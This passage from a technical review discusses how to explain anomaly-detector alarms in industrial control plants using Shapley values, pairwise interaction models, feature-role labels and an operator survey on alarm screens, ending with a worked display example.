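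Wever and colleagues also tested whether single scores can guide action. Tuning only the two settings with the highest Shapley values gave better results than tuning the two chosen by a method that counts individual effects but not interactions. So scores that include the effects of interactions, without identifying which settings interact, can be good enough for deciding where to start.

### Do accurate models need more interactions?

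If accurate detectors always relied on complicated interactions, a simple and faithful explanation would be out of reach. Bordt and von Luxburg tested the general form of this idea. They measured a classifier's average degree of interaction, which weights each order by the size of its effects:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\sum_S |S|\,|m(S)|\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\sum_S |m(S)|\bigr]}$$

The averages are taken over the inputs, and $m(S)$ is the Möbius value of group $S$ under marginal replacement. In the invented detector with level, pump and flow readings, the separate effects were 2, 1 and 3, the level-pump interaction was 4 and the three-way interaction was −3. Without the baseline, the degree for that one alarm is (2 + 1 + 3 + 2 × 4 + 3 × 3)/13, or about 1.8. The alarm that needs four devices has a degree of 4.

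The comparison of four types of classifier described earlier showed no simple relation between the degree of interaction and accuracy. Some, such as the nearest-neighbour classifier, had more interaction than their accuracy justified.

Bordt and von Luxburg add that a high degree of interaction does not make a model hard to explain, because a nearest-neighbour classifier can show the stored cases behind its decision. A plant detector that compares the current state with similar normal states could do the same, so its operator would not need interaction scores.

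### Models limited to pairs from the start

Another option is to build a model that contains no interactions beyond pairs. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes such a model, called GA²M:

$$y = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \ne j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

A person can plot each $f_j$ as a curve and each $f_{ij}$ as a heat map with one feature on each axis. These charts are the model itself, so an expert can correct it. For example, if a medical model has learned a misleading effect of asthma, a doctor can set that term to zero. *NODE-GAM* (2021) presents a neural version that learns in a single training run which pairs to include, and warns that its charts show associations, not causes.

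If a model contains no interactions beyond pairs, an exact explanation of order 2 is completely faithful under marginal replacement. Limiting the model to pairs may make it less accurate, but Bordt and von Luxburg mention reports that such models match the accuracy of black-box models on many datasets.

Forecasting detectors pose two additional problems. First, full pairwise models for SWaT's 51 forecasts would have 67,626 curves and heat maps in total, so training would have to remove nearly all of them. Second, squaring the forecast's error creates only pairwise interactions if the forecast is a sum of single-feature functions, but it can create interactions among four readings if the forecast includes pairwise terms. To limit the anomaly score to pairs, a designer has to restrict the score itself, as the squared Mahalanobis distance does, or forecast without pairwise terms. We found no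 test of a GA²M as a detector on SWaT or WADI.

### Describing how a feature acts

An explanation can also replace interaction values with a word for each feature. Oh proposed such labels in August 2026. For each feature, he compares its effect alone, which is the effect of inserting it into a reference state, with its effect in context, which is the effect of removing it from the observed state. He also measures the joint effect of all the other features without it. Six rules, applied in this order, give the label:

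- inactive: the effects alone and in context are both negligible;
- standalone: the two effects are nearly equal;
- reversed: the two effects have opposite signs;
- amplified: the effect is larger in context;
- redundant: the effect is smaller in context, and the other features reproduce at least half of what it lost;
- gated: the effect is smaller in context, and the other features do not reproduce it.

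Both devices have a Shapley value of 1/2 in the additive, AND and OR alarms, but their labels differ. Both are standalone in the additive alarm, amplified in the AND alarm and redundant in the OR alarm.

An interaction value cannot distinguish redundancy from gating because it measures only how much of a feature's effect disappears in context. The earlier examples of redundancy and gating both had an interaction of −1/4. In the redundancy example, two level sensors read high, and either reading is enough for the detector to output 1. In the gating example, the detector needs a running pump and a closed valve, but the valve is open.

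| | One of the two level sensors | The pump |
|---|---|---|
| Effect alone | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Effect in context | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| Effect of the other feature | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| Label | Redundant | Gated |

Only the fourth row differs. The second level sensor raises the output by as much as the first one would have, so the first adds nothing. The open valve lowers the output, so the pump's effect disappears and nothing replaces it. An operator who sees "redundant" knows that correcting one sensor will not end the alarm, and one who sees "gated" knows that the pump would matter if the valve closed.

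Oh tested the labels on models trained on known formulas. The labels were right for 74 per cent of redundant cases and 76 per cent of gated ones. Nearly the same rules worked about as well when applied to k-SII values together with the summed scores of all other features. Software that already computes k-SII can therefore produce the labels without a second method.

The labels add information that a SHAP score lacks. In the earlier comparison, about half of the pairs of entries with nearly equal SHAP values had different labels. A classifier that guessed the label from the SHAP value was right 37 per cent of the time, less often than if it had always guessed the most common label (47 per cent). However, the labels do not improve the search for interacting pairs. On the trained models, 86 to 91 per cent of the pairs that Oh's method ranked highest were real interactions, compared with 91 to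 95 per cent for established indices.

The result depends on how small an effect counts as negligible. By default, Oh sets this limit at a tenth of the standard deviation of the model's output. With this default, the labels agreed with those for the true formula in 95 per cent of cases, but agreement fell to 60 to 70 per cent when the limit was ten times smaller.

When one feature was almost a copy of another, boosted trees relied mainly on one, and the copy was labelled "inactive" in 72 per cent of cases. A working duplicate gauge in a plant could therefore look irrelevant. A label also summarises a feature's interactions with all the others, so it doesn't show which ones the feature interacts with, and opposite interactions can cancel. The valve in the earlier example, with interactions of 4 and −4, would be labelled "inactive", just as its Shapley value was 0.

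### Can people read interactions?

*EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for people without technical training, provides the most direct evidence. Only a few participants correctly read a heat map of two interacting features. One participant used the idea well, imagining a person of a certain age and weight and reading off a high chance of diabetes. Participants also wanted to choose the feature pairs themselves, but there are so many pairs that the study recommends having the software suggest the important ones. A participant who wanted to select age and blood sugar expected to see "some correlation between them". Someone who read a pair that way on a plant's alarm screen would mistake an interaction in the detector for a correlation in the data.

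Three machine-learning experts had similar wishes when the designers of *FINCH* (2025), a tool that displays higher-order interactions, asked what they needed. They wanted to see whether each feature or interaction raised or lowered the prediction, and what was unusual about the current case. These interviews guided the design but did not test whether anyone understood the finished charts. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) calls interactions of several features hard to visualise and asks for more user studies. Oh did not run a user study of his labels. Muschalik and colleagues warn that displays of higher-order interactions may overload users, who could then misread them.

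The evidence for simple models is better than the evidence for interaction displays. *NODE-GAM* summarises three studies of additive models, which show one curve per feature. In one study, by Kaur and colleagues, people answered questions more accurately and with less mental effort with an additive model than with SHAP. This favours models that are readable by design, but it does not show that people can also understand pairwise terms.

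A more faithful explanation does not necessarily help the person who reads it. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, found that even scores for single features helped people only marginally in their task and sometimes led to worse decisions.

### What seven operators said about longer lists

The only evidence we found from people who work with industrial control systems is the survey by Fung and colleagues. They asked the seven participants to rate hypothetical alarm screens from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). The screens differed in how many devices they listed and in how often the attacked device would be missing from the list. This is the average rating for each combination, with the share of attacks missed in brackets:

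| Devices listed | High error rate | Medium error rate | Low error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 (70%) | 2.00 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) |
| 5 | 1.57 (50%) | 2.57 (30%) | 4.14 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.57 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) | 4.29 (5%) |
| 20 | 2.14 (30%) | 3.14 (10%) | 4.43 (5%) |

A list of all 34 devices, which always includes the attacked one, scored only 2.43. Fung and colleagues conclude that operators prefer lists of 10 to 20 devices. At medium error rates, which roughly match those of their best combined method on SWaT, participants found a list of 20 devices moderately useful.

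But the longer lists in this survey also had lower error rates. When the error rates were equal, the shorter list scored higher in three of five comparisons. At 40 per cent, two devices scored 2.00 and ten scored 1.57. At 30 per cent, five devices scored 2.57 and 20 scored 2.14. At 10 per cent, five devices scored a full point higher than 20. Two and ten devices tied at 20 per cent. The longer list scored higher only at 5 per cent, by 0.14, which is the effect of one participant changing one answer by one point. So the participants apparently accepted long lists because those lists missed fewer attacks, not because they wanted more to read. Each question also showed three error rates together, which may have affected the ratings by making 10 per cent look good next to 50 and bad next to 5.

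If four rows of a ten-row list go to interacting pairs, only six are left for individual devices, and the list will probably miss the attacked device more often. It is safer to keep the device list and show the interaction in an extra column.

The survey did not show participants any interactions. Two of the seven said the scores could give them context on how the system's components relate, but a list of single scores provides little of that context. A useful next experiment would give operators the same alarms with and without a named pair of interacting features, and measure how long they take to find the cause and how often they get it right.

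### What to display for one alarm

On the sample screen from that survey, the pressure sensor DPIT301, the valve MV302 and the pump P302 have the highest scores, and the other seven scores add up to 3.49. Suppose these scores are Shapley values of the detector's error, and the software finds the following split. The split is invented, but it adds up to the scores on the screen.

| Device | Score | On its own | Shared with another device |
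|---|---|---|---|
| DPIT301 | 10.11 | 3.11 | 7.00 with MV302 |
| MV302 | 8.74 | 1.74 | 7.00 with DPIT301 |
| P302 | 2.03 | 2.03 | – |

The pair's interaction is 14, and each device's score contains half of it. Whether to show this depends on all three quantities.

Adding the pair makes the explanation more faithful, raising $R^2$ over the eight coalitions of these three devices from 0.58 with the scores alone to 1.

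Next, the software repeats the estimate with another set of reference states. Suppose the pair's value changes from 14.0 to 13.2, while a three-way value for the same devices changes from 0.5 to −0.6. The software shows the pair's value because it is stable enough, and leaves out the three-way value because it could be noise.

The pair also has to be worth the reader's effort, and here it changes what the operator should expect. Suppose the alarm threshold is 10 and the ten listed devices account for the whole error of 24.37. If DPIT301 returned to its reference value, the error would fall by 3.11 + 14, to 7.26, and the alarm would end. Someone who reads the scores as separate effects would expect the error to fall only to 14.26 and the alarm to continue. Returning only MV302 to its reference value would also end the alarm.

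The screen should therefore keep all ten devices in their current order and add the two columns from the table above. A sentence above the list can name the pair: "More than half of this alarm comes from DPIT301 and MV302 in combination. Check them together." It shouldn't call the pair a cause, because the calculation describes the detector. The operator still has to compare the pressure reading and the valve's actual position with the control logic. A heat map would probably not help, because few people in *EUCA* could read one.

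If the pair had failed either of the first two checks, the plain list of ten would be the better screen. The alarm that needs four devices is such a case, because pairs reach an $R^2$ of only 0.37 with k-SII and six equal pair scores would look like six separate problems. For that alarm, the software should name the four devices as one group, but only if it has confirmed that returning any one of them to normal ends the alarm.
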